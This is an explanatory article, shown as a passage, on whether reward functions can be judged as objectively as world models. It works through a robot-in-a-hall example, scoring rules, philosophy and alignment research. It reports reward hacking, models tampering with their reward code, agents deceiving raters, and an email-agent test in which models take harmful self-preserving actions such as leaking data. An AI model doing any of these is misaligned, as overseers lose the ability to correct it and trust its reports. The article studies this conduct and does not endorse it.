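# Whether Reward Functions Can Be Evaluated Objectively, and How Their Quality Is Assessed

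## Reward functions, world models and how predictions are scored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over the long run. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers have used the method to teach robots to walk, programs to play chess and Go, and chatbots to give answers that people like. Every such project needs someone to supply a reward function, and people can ask whether that function is a good one.

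Many agents also contain a world model, which predicts what will happen next, given the situation and the action. Engineers grade world models by a well-understood method, comparing their predictions with what happens. Researchers and philosophers disagree over whether reward functions can be graded in a comparable way. Many think they can't, because no observation can show a goal to be false.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

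A robot stands in a hall, with a kitchen on its left and a study on its right. The hall, the kitchen and the study are the *states*, the situations the robot can be in. In the hall it has two *actions*, left and right. Its wheels sometimes slip and carry it into the wrong room, so each action has *transition probabilities*, the chances of reaching each room. After "left", the robot reaches the kitchen with probability 0.9 and the study with probability 0.1, and after "right" these probabilities are swapped. A run ends when the robot enters either room.

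All of this describes the environment but not the robot's goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, calls such an environment a controlled Markov process. Adding a reward function turns it into a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.) Many reward functions can be added to the same hall. One owner might give the robot a reward of 1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for entering the study, and another might do the reverse.

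The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards along a course of behaviour, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that enters the kitchen on its first step has a return of 1, and a robot that waits one step first has a return of 0.9. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each situation. If the reward is for entering the kitchen, the policy "always left" has an expected return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and "always right" has 0.1. If the reward is for entering the study, these values swap. Training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

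Reward is easy to confuse with value. A *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect from a state onward, under some policy. The robot gets no reward for standing in the hall, but under "always left" the hall has a value of 0.9, because the kitchen is one step away. Suppose a learning system asks the owner to grade the hall, the owner gives it 0.9 for that reason, and the system mistakes the grade for a reward for every step the robot spends there. If the robot can also wait, waiting forever returns 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which is 9, while setting off for the kitchen returns about 0.9, so the robot never leaves the hall. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small canonical example, that a learner that reads human judgements of value as judgements of reward ends up severely misaligned, and that even a slight conflation can be enough.

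A *utility function*, a term from decision theory, ranks outcomes numerically to represent an agent's preferences, and an outcome can count even if no signal of it reaches the agent. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates how maximising utility differs from maximising a reward signal with two chess programs. The utility maximiser tries to reach a winning position on the board, while the reward maximiser tries to make its sensors report the highest reward, which it can do by winning or by other means. The terms are used loosely, however, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines its reward functions over whole outcomes, which makes them similar to utility functions. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) warns that words such as "utility" and "value" bring moral associations to what began as a formal accounting device, although a utility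 function need not measure anything of moral worth.

A *reward model* is a reward function that a program learns from data. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the approach partly because users often understand a task only implicitly and could not write the rule down. Their plan was to learn the reward function from interaction with the user and then to optimise it with reinforcement learning. For language models the data are mostly comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, training works on pairs of answers to the same prompt and pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the other. One common form, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a gap in scores into a probability of choice:

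$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Scores of 2 and 0 therefore predict that people will pick A about 88% of the time, and engineers can check that prediction against people's actual choices.

In work on world models, "reward model" has a different meaning. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the three standard parts of a world model and uses it to mean a predictor of the reward the environment will give. That predictor can also be checked against experience. But if a robot correctly predicts that it will receive a reward of 1 in the kitchen, its accuracy doesn't show whether 1 was the right reward to give.

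### Scoring a world model

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model back to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In reinforcement learning, the term often has the narrower meaning of a learned transition function plus a predictor of reward, while elsewhere it also covers general-purpose simulators. When the agent cannot observe the whole state, the model must also infer it from the history of observations and actions. The robot in the hall can see where it is, so its world model only has to predict the chance of a slip.

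Suppose engineers send the robot off 100 times and it slips in 10 of the trials. One world model had predicted slips with a probability of 10%, a rival with 40%. No single trial refutes either of them, since both allow for both results. The usual measure is the *log-likelihood*: for every trial, take the probability that the model gave to what in fact happened, take its natural logarithm, and add up the results. For the model that predicted 10%,

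$$10 \ln 0.1 + 90 \ln 0.9 = 10(-2.303) + 90(-0.105) \approx -32.5$$

and for the model that predicted 40%,

$$10 \ln 0.4 + 90 \ln 0.6 = 10(-0.916) + 90(-0.511) \approx -55.1$$

Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the score nearer to zero is better. The 40% model does better on each of the 10 slips and worse on each of the 90 ordinary trials, and it loses more on the ordinary trials than it gains on the slips. The gap of 22.6 means that the 10% model gave the observed run of results a probability about 6.7 billion times as high as the 40% model did. The sums don't include a reward, so both totals are the same whether the owner wants the robot in the kitchen or in the study.

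Tests of larger world models also use the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes. The evaluation code in *One Life to Learn* (2025) requires any model to generate a likely next state and to give the log-probability of a next state that the tester supplies. *WorldPrediction* (2025) uses a coarser check, whether the model gives an observed change its highest likelihood under the action that caused it. In the hall, the 10% model and the 40% model would both pass that check on the 90 ordinary trials and fail it on the 10 slips, so the logarithmic score is needed to separate them.

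Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves, gives a forecaster a reason to report what she believes. Suppose she believes that the robot slips 10% of the time, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual result. If she reports a slip probability of $p$, her expected score is $0.1p + 0.9(1 - p) = 0.9 - 0.8p$, which is highest at $p = 0$. She expects 0.82 if she reports her real belief and 0.90 if she claims that the robot never slips, so this rule rewards misreporting. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is $0.1 \ln p + 0.9 \ln(1 - p)$. Its slope, $0.1/p - 0.9/(1 - p)$, is zero only at $p = 0.1$, so her best report is her real belief. If she claimed that slips never happen, she would receive an infinite penalty at the first slip.

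A scoring rule with this property is *proper*. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score, for an event drawn from some probability distribution, by issuing that very distribution as the forecast. It is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the same condition for penalties, where lower is better:

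$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

Here $Q$ is the event's true distribution, $P$ is the forecast, and $S(P, Q)$ is the expected penalty. The logarithmic score carries a minus sign in this convention, and the two models in the hall have penalties of 32.5 and 55.1.

The idea came from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. His penalty is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). This rule is strictly proper too and favours the 10% model here, with an average penalty of 0.09 against 0.18, although two proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Propriety also matters for training. Choosing the model with the best logarithmic score is equivalent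 to maximum likelihood estimation, and on the 100 trials it gives a slip probability of exactly 10%. One condition is that the forecast must not affect the event. This holds for the robot, because the model's predictions do not change how often the wheels slip. It fails for the gymnast in Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, whose handstand succeeds with whatever probability the gymnast believes it will.

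### Three questions about a reward function

The question of whether a reward function is good can mean whether its goal is right, whether it matches what some person wants, or whether training on it produces the wanted behaviour. People often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ.

Suppose the owner rewards the robot for entering the study because its camera can read a lodger's private letters there. The reward function matches the owner's wish exactly, and training on it works. If anything is wrong, it is the goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats the choice of a goal for an artificial agent as a normative question, and points out that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly notes that a clearly expressed intention may still be faulty.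 The example also shows why it matters whose wishes count. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, much alignment research has pictured one machine serving one operator.

Asking about the match takes the person's wishes as given. The *target reward* is the function that would express exactly what the person wants, if anyone could write it down; the *proxy reward* is the function that the agent actually optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats the target as unknown to the agent and the proxy as an approximation to it, built for instance from a record of human choices. Sometimes an exact match does not exist. Abel and colleagues separate the task that a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it to the agent, and prove that for some tasks no Markov reward function will do. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the designer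 accepts any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Every reward function that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one equally good too. (A looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ a little in return, does allow a solution.)

More often the mismatch is an oversight. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the target, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found it in standard test environments for simulated humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two scripted policies earned close to the same reward on walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. There were only two raters, both of whom also wrote the paper, but hopping backwards is a fairly clear case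 of reward hacking.

Even a function that matches the person's wishes may teach badly. A robot arm that receives a reward only on finishing its task may never finish by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for progress along the way. *Reward shaping* is the careful version, which adds terms that speed up learning and leave the best policy as it was; careless additions change the goal. How much the wording of a reward can matter is visible in a run that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports from Eureka, a method in which a language model writes reward functions as computer code. Eureka wrote eight functions for the same task, pressing a button, and trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. *RDA* (2026) builds this dependence on training into its definition of the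 design problem:

$$R^\star \in \arg\max_{R} \; S(L(E, R), I)$$

$L(E, R)$ is the policy that the learning procedure $L$ produces in environment $E$ from reward function $R$, and $S$ scores how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction $I$. Under this definition, a reward function's quality depends only on the behaviour it leads to, so the best reward function for one learning procedure may be a poor one for another.

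A system can also do well on every measure available during training and still go wrong afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), use the title term for cases like this, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal even though the specification was correct. Reward hacking has a different cause and remedy, because there the specification itself is flawed, but one problem can lead to the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which models that had learned to exploit small flaws, such as a reward for flattery, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

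A good score for the world model doesn't show that the reward function is good, and improving the world model can even make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if the reward model used in planning is biased, a better transition model may only make the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the hall example, suppose the owner wants the robot in the kitchen, but the proxy mistakenly rewards the study, and the robot's world model puts the chance of a slip at 60% when it is really 10%. The robot goes left, expecting to slip into the study, and reaches the kitchen nine times in ten. Correcting the world model to 10% raises its log-likelihood on the 100 trials from about −87.6 to −32.5, but the robot then goes right and reaches the kitchen only one time in ten. Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible policy as measured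 by the target reward, rises from 0 to 0.8.

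## The argument that reality tests beliefs but not goals

The idea that observation can refute a belief but not a goal is much older than machine learning. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", which in his sense include desires and aversions as well as emotions. He argued that a passion, unlike a belief, has no "representative quality". It isn't a copy of how things are, so it can't be an inaccurate one. If a robot is in the study, its owner would be mistaken to believe that it is in the kitchen, but she could want it to be there without making any mistake.

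People do give up some goals when they learn that a belief was false. The owner may want the robot in the kitchen only because she thinks the kettle is there, and she will change her mind when she learns that it is in the study. Her goal was tea, and the kitchen was a means to it. Hume allowed for such cases and held that the fault, strictly speaking, lies in the belief. Many of the reward functions that engineers write give reward for a means to some further goal, and experience can show that the means doesn't work. Hume's argument applies to the goals that remain once all the beliefs behind them are correct.

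Many scholars read Hume as saying that passions contain no ideas at all and so cannot conflict with a belief. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002) disputes that reading and points out that Hume never quite says so. The argument about reward functions doesn't need a claim this strong, because the rule "+1 for entering the kitchen" refers to the kitchen without stating that the robot is there or that anything else is the case.

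Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, gave the best-known illustration of the contrast. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Intention* explains this as a difference in "direction of fit", a term that came into use after the book. A world model is like the detective's list, and a reward function is like the shopper's.

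The metaphor of direction of fit is less clear than it looks. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the robot will reach the kitchen, the owner wants it to, and it goes into the study instead. The result fails to match the forecast and the wish in the same way. The difference is that the forecaster should revise the forecast, while the owner needn't revise the wish. Frost (2012), in a dissertation on Anscombe's distinction, calls direction of fit a hopeless idea because it suggests a symmetry between thinking and acting that doesn't exist. Frost would explain the distinction by the norms of each activity. On that view, a mismatch counts against a forecast only given the norm that forecasts should match results. Goals have no agreed norm of that kind, unless some goals are correct whatever anyone wants, as moral realists hold.

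### One record and two rewards

The hall makes the argument easy to check with numbers. Suppose that in the 100 trials the engineers sent the robot left every time, so that it reached the kitchen 90 times and slipped into the study 10 times. One candidate reward function gives +1 for entering the kitchen, and the other gives +1 for entering the study. The probability of the whole record, given a reward function $R$, is

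$$P(\text{record} \mid R) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the chance of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The engineers chose "left" each time, so this factor is 1 throughout. The other factor is the chance of a slip or of an ordinary trial, which doesn't depend on $R$. The record therefore has a probability of $0.9^{90} \times 0.1^{10}$, or about $7.6 \times 10^{-15}$, under either reward. An observer who began by thinking the two rewards equally likely to be the right one should still think so afterwards, while the same trials favour the 10% world model over the 40% one by a factor of about 6.7 billion.

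The two rewards give the record different totals, 90 points and 10 points. The low total shows that "always left" is a poor policy for anyone who wants the robot in the study, not that the study reward is flawed. The 40% world model is at fault when it gets a poor score, but a reward function scores behaviour, so a poor score from it counts against the behaviour.

The calculation would give a different result if the robot had chosen its own directions after training. A robot that keeps going left was probably trained on the kitchen reward, and researchers have proved how much an observer can infer from such behavior. But the behavior is evidence of which reward the engineers used, not of whether it was the right one.

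In a second case, from *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines training an agent to play Reversi in the way AlphaZero learned board games, by playing against itself. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the agent gets better and better at winning. With the signs swapped, it gets better and better at losing, and becomes superhuman at what amounts to a different game, "Anti-Reversi". The board and the legal moves are the same for both agents, so a world model that is accurate for one is accurate for the other. But every return changes sign, so the best policy for one agent is the worst for the other. A computer can determine with certainty who won a game of Reversi, which gives training a very clean signal, but a person still has to decide whether winning earns +1 or −1.

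### *AGI Ruin* and the training of goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this old point about minds into a prediction about machine learning. His essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect highly capable AI to kill everyone. In item 21, he argues that a question such as what the environment is really like has a single answer, or a narrow range of them. A network with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and gradient descent corrects the belief by adjusting the network's numbers in small steps to reduce the measured error. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back". For a utility function, he wrote, there are instead "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints".

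A reflectively coherent fixpoint is a set of goals that an agent would keep after examining them. Suppose the robot in the hall has the kitchen reward and could rewrite its own reward function. If it keeps that reward, it will go left and reach the kitchen with probability 0.9, but if it switches to the study reward, it will go right and reach the kitchen with probability only 0.1. Switching is therefore a bad idea by its current reward. A robot with the study reward would keep its reward for the same reason, so both goals are reflectively coherent fixpoints. In contrast, a robot that puts the chance of a slip at 40% has reason to move its estimate towards 10% after 100 trials, whichever reward it has.

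Training does act on goals to some extent. If a policy takes the robot to the wrong room during training, it earns less reward and the training procedure changes it. Yudkowsky is concerned with goals that match in every training case but differ elsewhere, as with the agent that had learned to go to the coin's usual place. Training cannot separate such goals, whereas prediction errors continue to lead to corrections in new situations. He concluded that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." In his example, human evolution, natural selection favoured our ancestors strictly by how many descendants they left, but it produced people whose abilities extended to Moon landings and who also invented contraception.

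Item 21 therefore combines a point of logic with a forecast. The logical point is Hume's, and the hall illustrates it. The forecast is that training will improve abilities while leaving goals off target. This doesn't follow from the logic alone, because it also depends on how networks generalize from what they have learned. Experiments can provide evidence about this, and a single case from evolution is weak support for the forecast. *AGI Ruin* doesn't argue that nobody could ever tell a good reward function from a bad one. Yudkowsky writes that none of the difficulties is impossible to overcome in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He fears that they will have to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

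Items 18 and 20 are about rewards that come from people's ratings. According to item 18, ratings don't reliably show whether an action was good, because an agent can also get a high rating by deceiving the raters or by taking control of whatever produces the ratings. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea but in practice is the same reward function as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one. They are the same because the agent can only be penalized when someone catches the lie.

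Item 20 applies even if the agent deceives nobody. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Unlike random errors, which would tend to cancel out over many ratings, these persist, so a program that learns to match the ratings as closely as possible will learn the errors too.

### Predicting the ratings

One objection is that people can predict rewards like anything else. A rating is an event, and the logarithmic score works for a reward model's forecasts of ratings just as it does for forecasts of slips. A reward model therefore seems as testable as a world model.

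Suppose the owner wants the robot in the kitchen and rates it from photographs, but mistakes the study for the kitchen when the study lamp is off. She looks at 50 photographs of the robot in the kitchen and 50 of it in the study, including 10 taken with the lamp off. She approves of 60, the 50 from the kitchen and the 10 from the dark study. One reward model predicts approval whenever the robot is in the kitchen, and it is right about 90 of the 100 photographs. Another predicts approval whenever the robot is in the kitchen or the room is dark. It is right about all 100, so it is clearly the better model if the two are judged by their predictions.

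A robot that optimises the less accurate model goes left and reaches the kitchen nine times in ten. If it optimises the more accurate model and can switch off the study lamp, it expects full approval in either room, so it has no reason to prefer the kitchen. If it happens to go right, it reaches the kitchen one time in ten, and its regret is 0.8.

The more accurate reward model is a good world model of the owner. The test on the 100 photographs measures how well it predicts what she will approve. To conclude that the reward model is good to optimise, we also have to assume that what she approves is what she wants, which the test doesn't check.

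Other observations can test part of it. Whether she mistook the study for the kitchen is a question of fact that she could settle by walking down the hall, but she couldn't learn that way whether the kitchen was the right room to want. So people can find and correct at least those rating errors that are errors of fact, although Yudkowsky expects them to lose this ability with systems whose plans they can't follow.

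*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, applies the same contrast to a model already in use. Suppose a flaw in the training data has taught the model that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. When this habit produces a wrong answer, and some code then fails to compile or a simulated bridge behaves strangely, the model has a reason to trace the fault and stop relying on the habit, whatever its goals are. Suppose another flaw has taught it to value seeming nice and also making people dependent on it. If the model notices this second desire, no such failure shows that the desire is an error, and the model's existing desires determine whether it drops it.

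The essay also gives a reason why sloppy training still produces capable systems. If engineers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model would still know more than before. Many kinds of data teach general ability, but only signals that people set up deliberately teach a model to share their values, so mistakes in those signals matter more. The author considers whether a model might want to have whatever values its trainers intend. That desire would repair other flaws, but the trainers would first have to instil it cleanly. The essay reports no experiments, and its examples show only how this difference between ability and values could arise.

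### A theorem about competent agents

A mathematical result supports the idea that agents with very different goals need the same beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it.

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process, like the hall before anyone adds a reward. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, transition probabilities that stay the same over time, and a route from every state to every other. (The robot would need a way back into the hall.) The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input along with the history so far. Goals are built from steps such as "reach this state next" or "reach it eventually", which can form sequences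 or alternatives. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. From such a policy, anyone can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

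For the robot's 10% chance of slipping, the error is at most about 0.045 for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, and at most about 0.014 with $n = 1{,}001$.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it picks. In the hall, one might ask the robot to go left 100 times and to commit, by its first action, to slipping either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. It succeeds if the number of slips matches its choice. With a true slip rate of 10%, the best choice is "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 9 and "at most $k$" from 10 upwards. The value of $k$ at which the robot changes its choice reveals the slip rate that its behaviour depends on. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on trained agents, and it recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's standard of competence.

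An agent's goals determine how much it has to know, because reality corrects its beliefs only where its success depends on them. A second theorem in the paper shows that when agents are perfect at immediate goals, which must be reached in the very next state, nobody can extract a useful estimate of the transition probabilities from their policies. To have the best chance of going from the hall to the kitchen in one step, the robot only needs to know that "left" is the better action, which is true whether the slip rate is 10% or 40%. A competent agent may also have learned nothing about rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit on the error at $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

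The theorem supports the half of Yudkowsky's argument that concerns beliefs. Agents trained by different people for different ends must all arrive at roughly the same transition probabilities if each is competent at enough goals. The theorem does not establish the half that concerns goals. Its agents are given their goals from outside and can pursue any of them, so their competence does not show which goal is worth pursuing. The theorem also leaves open whether people can judge goals in some other way.

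Richens and colleagues point out that any two of a policy, a goal and a world model help to find the third. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method works out a world model from a policy and a goal. This symmetry does not mean that goals can be tested against reality as world models can. The error in their theorem is the distance between the estimated world model and $P$, which is a fact about the environment. A goal recovered from a policy is the agent's goal, and the environment contains no true goal to measure it against.

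### Whether judging is easier than doing

In a 2024 essay, Beren Millidge argued, contrary to Yudkowsky, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. His main reason was that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In systems trained on human feedback, the reward model is often just a small layer on top of a large language model, and engineers find it much easier to train than the policy. A judge can also deal with uncertainty by assuming the worst, while an agent needs to explore. Finally, people write about their values so extensively that language models learn about them with little extra effort. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a review of the dispute, illustrates the general point with the author's own firm opposition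 to making a super-plague, which he holds despite having no idea how to make one.

These are good reasons to expect a capable system to know what people would approve of. But they don't refute the logical point, because a reward model that is easy to train can still accurately model a mistaken rater. The comparison with proofs is also imperfect, because no rules define a good outcome in advance the way logic defines a valid proof. Millidge left open which values an AI should have, and he granted that a policy trained directly against a reward model might find cases that the reward model scores wrongly.

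Byrnes replied mainly that understanding people's wishes is different from having a robust motivation to fulfil them. A reliable wish to be helpful can guide an AI in situations far beyond its training, as Millidge expects. The two disagree about whether training would produce such a wish and whether it would last. Byrnes has in mind an AI that generates ideas, selects the ones that hold up, and builds on them without supervision, as human science has done. Such an AI would keep creating new options for itself and new ways of thinking about them. Its knowledge would stay accurate because it could keep checking against the world whether ideas are true and whether plans work, but there is no equivalent test of whether things are good or bad.

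Byrnes attributed part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who follow every step of the AI's work can figure out what they want as new options appear, but they can't do this if the AI works alone for a long time. He leaned towards pessimism, with little confidence.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute the evolutionary example, arguing that humans turned out rather well by evolution's standard, since the species is thriving and most people still want children. Byrnes thinks evolution is a loose analogy for AI training, and replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the drives of early humans, leaves, and returns after 100,000 years. Suppose she finds that people have replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule. This is a disaster if she wanted them to spread their DNA, but fine if she wanted them to spread their genes in any form. Either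 wish would have led her to design the same early humans. As in the hall, the record of what happened fits both goals, so it can't settle whether the result is a success.

One reader objected that case law, philosophy and millions of personal stories give a language model a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev's drives could provide. Byrnes answered that he was worried about AI that learns on its own without limit. He thought that such AI did not exist yet and that evidence from the models of early 2025 therefore could not settle the matter. Experiments on current models can still test the narrower question of how far a value spreads beyond the examples used to train it.

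### Experiments on how far trained values spread

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published such experiments in 2026. Both groups used *midtraining*, an extra stage of training on documents written for the purpose. It comes after a language model's general training on text and before its training in how to behave.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, built a case that closely resembles the hall. They had chat transcripts that expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or just because they like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They gave one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, documents about the first specification,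 and gave another copy documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts. Afterwards the first copy preferred affordable items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The transcripts fit both values equally well, and the added documents determined which one the model learned. This is useful to developers who know which value they want, since a written explanation can evidently steer a model when the examples fit more than one value. But the researchers chose which specification to write, and no result in the experiment shows that affordability is a better value than patriotism.

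The same method had a large effect in a more realistic test, in which the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by harmful means such as leaking confidential information. Two models were trained on documents about a specification that discussed self-preservation, and then on short conversations showing the intended behaviour. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. An established method, which trains on conversations together with written reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. The test scenario was unlike the short conversations, so the trained behaviour carried over to new circumstances. With much more training data, however, the established method caught up on Qwen3-32B, where both methods brought the rate near zero, and Li and colleagues accept that the advantage may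 not last under heavy training in reasoning.

They also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed rules, making it about as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. Once developers have decided what counts as harmful, they can therefore test which way of stating a goal teaches it best.

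OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports much weaker effects. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (pieces of words), in which fictional AI systems behave well. Another was trained on the same number in which they behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in earlier work with the same documents. On five of seven sets of chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad behavior scored about the same. On one of the other two, which tested concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad behavior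 did better. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the intended behaviour, and found that either alone did far less than both together. OpenAI gave no such examples, used only one collection of mostly fictional scenarios, and noted that 340 million tokens might be too few.

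OpenAI's runs provide evidence both for and against Yudkowsky's forecast. The three versions scored similarly on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made no significant difference to their abilities, as he would expect. But on nearly all the chat tests, scores for good behaviour rose along with ability during reinforcement learning that rewarded only mathematics, coding and reasoning. The researchers did not rule out that the extra documents had made the models better at recognising a test, which would raise scores without changing what the models do elsewhere.

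## Arguments that some goals are better than others by any standard

Even if no observation can refute a goal, it might fail some other test. Many philosophers think a person's preferences are faulty if they conflict with one another. Some also hold that certain things are wrong or irrational to want, even for someone whose preferences are fully consistent.

### Coherent preferences

The standard test of whether preferences fit together comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who stated it in the 1940s as a short list of axioms. The axioms apply to preferences among lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. For the owner of the robot in the hall, they say the following:

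- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes the kitchen at least as much as the hall, and the hall at least as much as the study, she likes the kitchen at least as much as the study.
- *Independence*: if she prefers the kitchen to the hall, she also prefers a coin toss between the kitchen and the study to a coin toss between the hall and the study.
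- *Continuity*: if she ranks the hall between the other two rooms, some mixture of kitchen and study is exactly as good to her as the hall for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose the owner is indifferent between leaving the robot in the hall and a lottery with a 30% chance of the kitchen and a 70% chance of the study. If the kitchen has a utility of 1 and the study 0, the hall must have 0.3. Sending the robot left has an expected utility of 0.9 and sending it right 0.1, so she prefers sending it left to leaving it in the hall, and leaving it there to sending it right. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

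Suppose a neighbour's preferences are the reverse of hers. He satisfies the axioms too, because if $u$ represents her preferences, $-u$ represents his. The same argument applies to any coherent goal, so the axioms cannot favour a goal over its exact opposite.

Beliefs can also be tested for coherence. Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The 10% and 40% world models from the hall both pass this test, so the 100 trials are needed to choose between them. Coherent preferences have no obvious second test of this kind.

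### What a reward function can express

A utility function can assign a single number to a whole course of events, whereas a reward function assigns a number to each step, and these are added up to give the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this difference doesn't matter, and that maximising expected total reward covers everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which preferences this "reward hypothesis" holds for.

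The four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, since one can then define the reward for each step as the change in utility that it brings. For a Markov reward function, which sees only the latest step, Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth axiom. It requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

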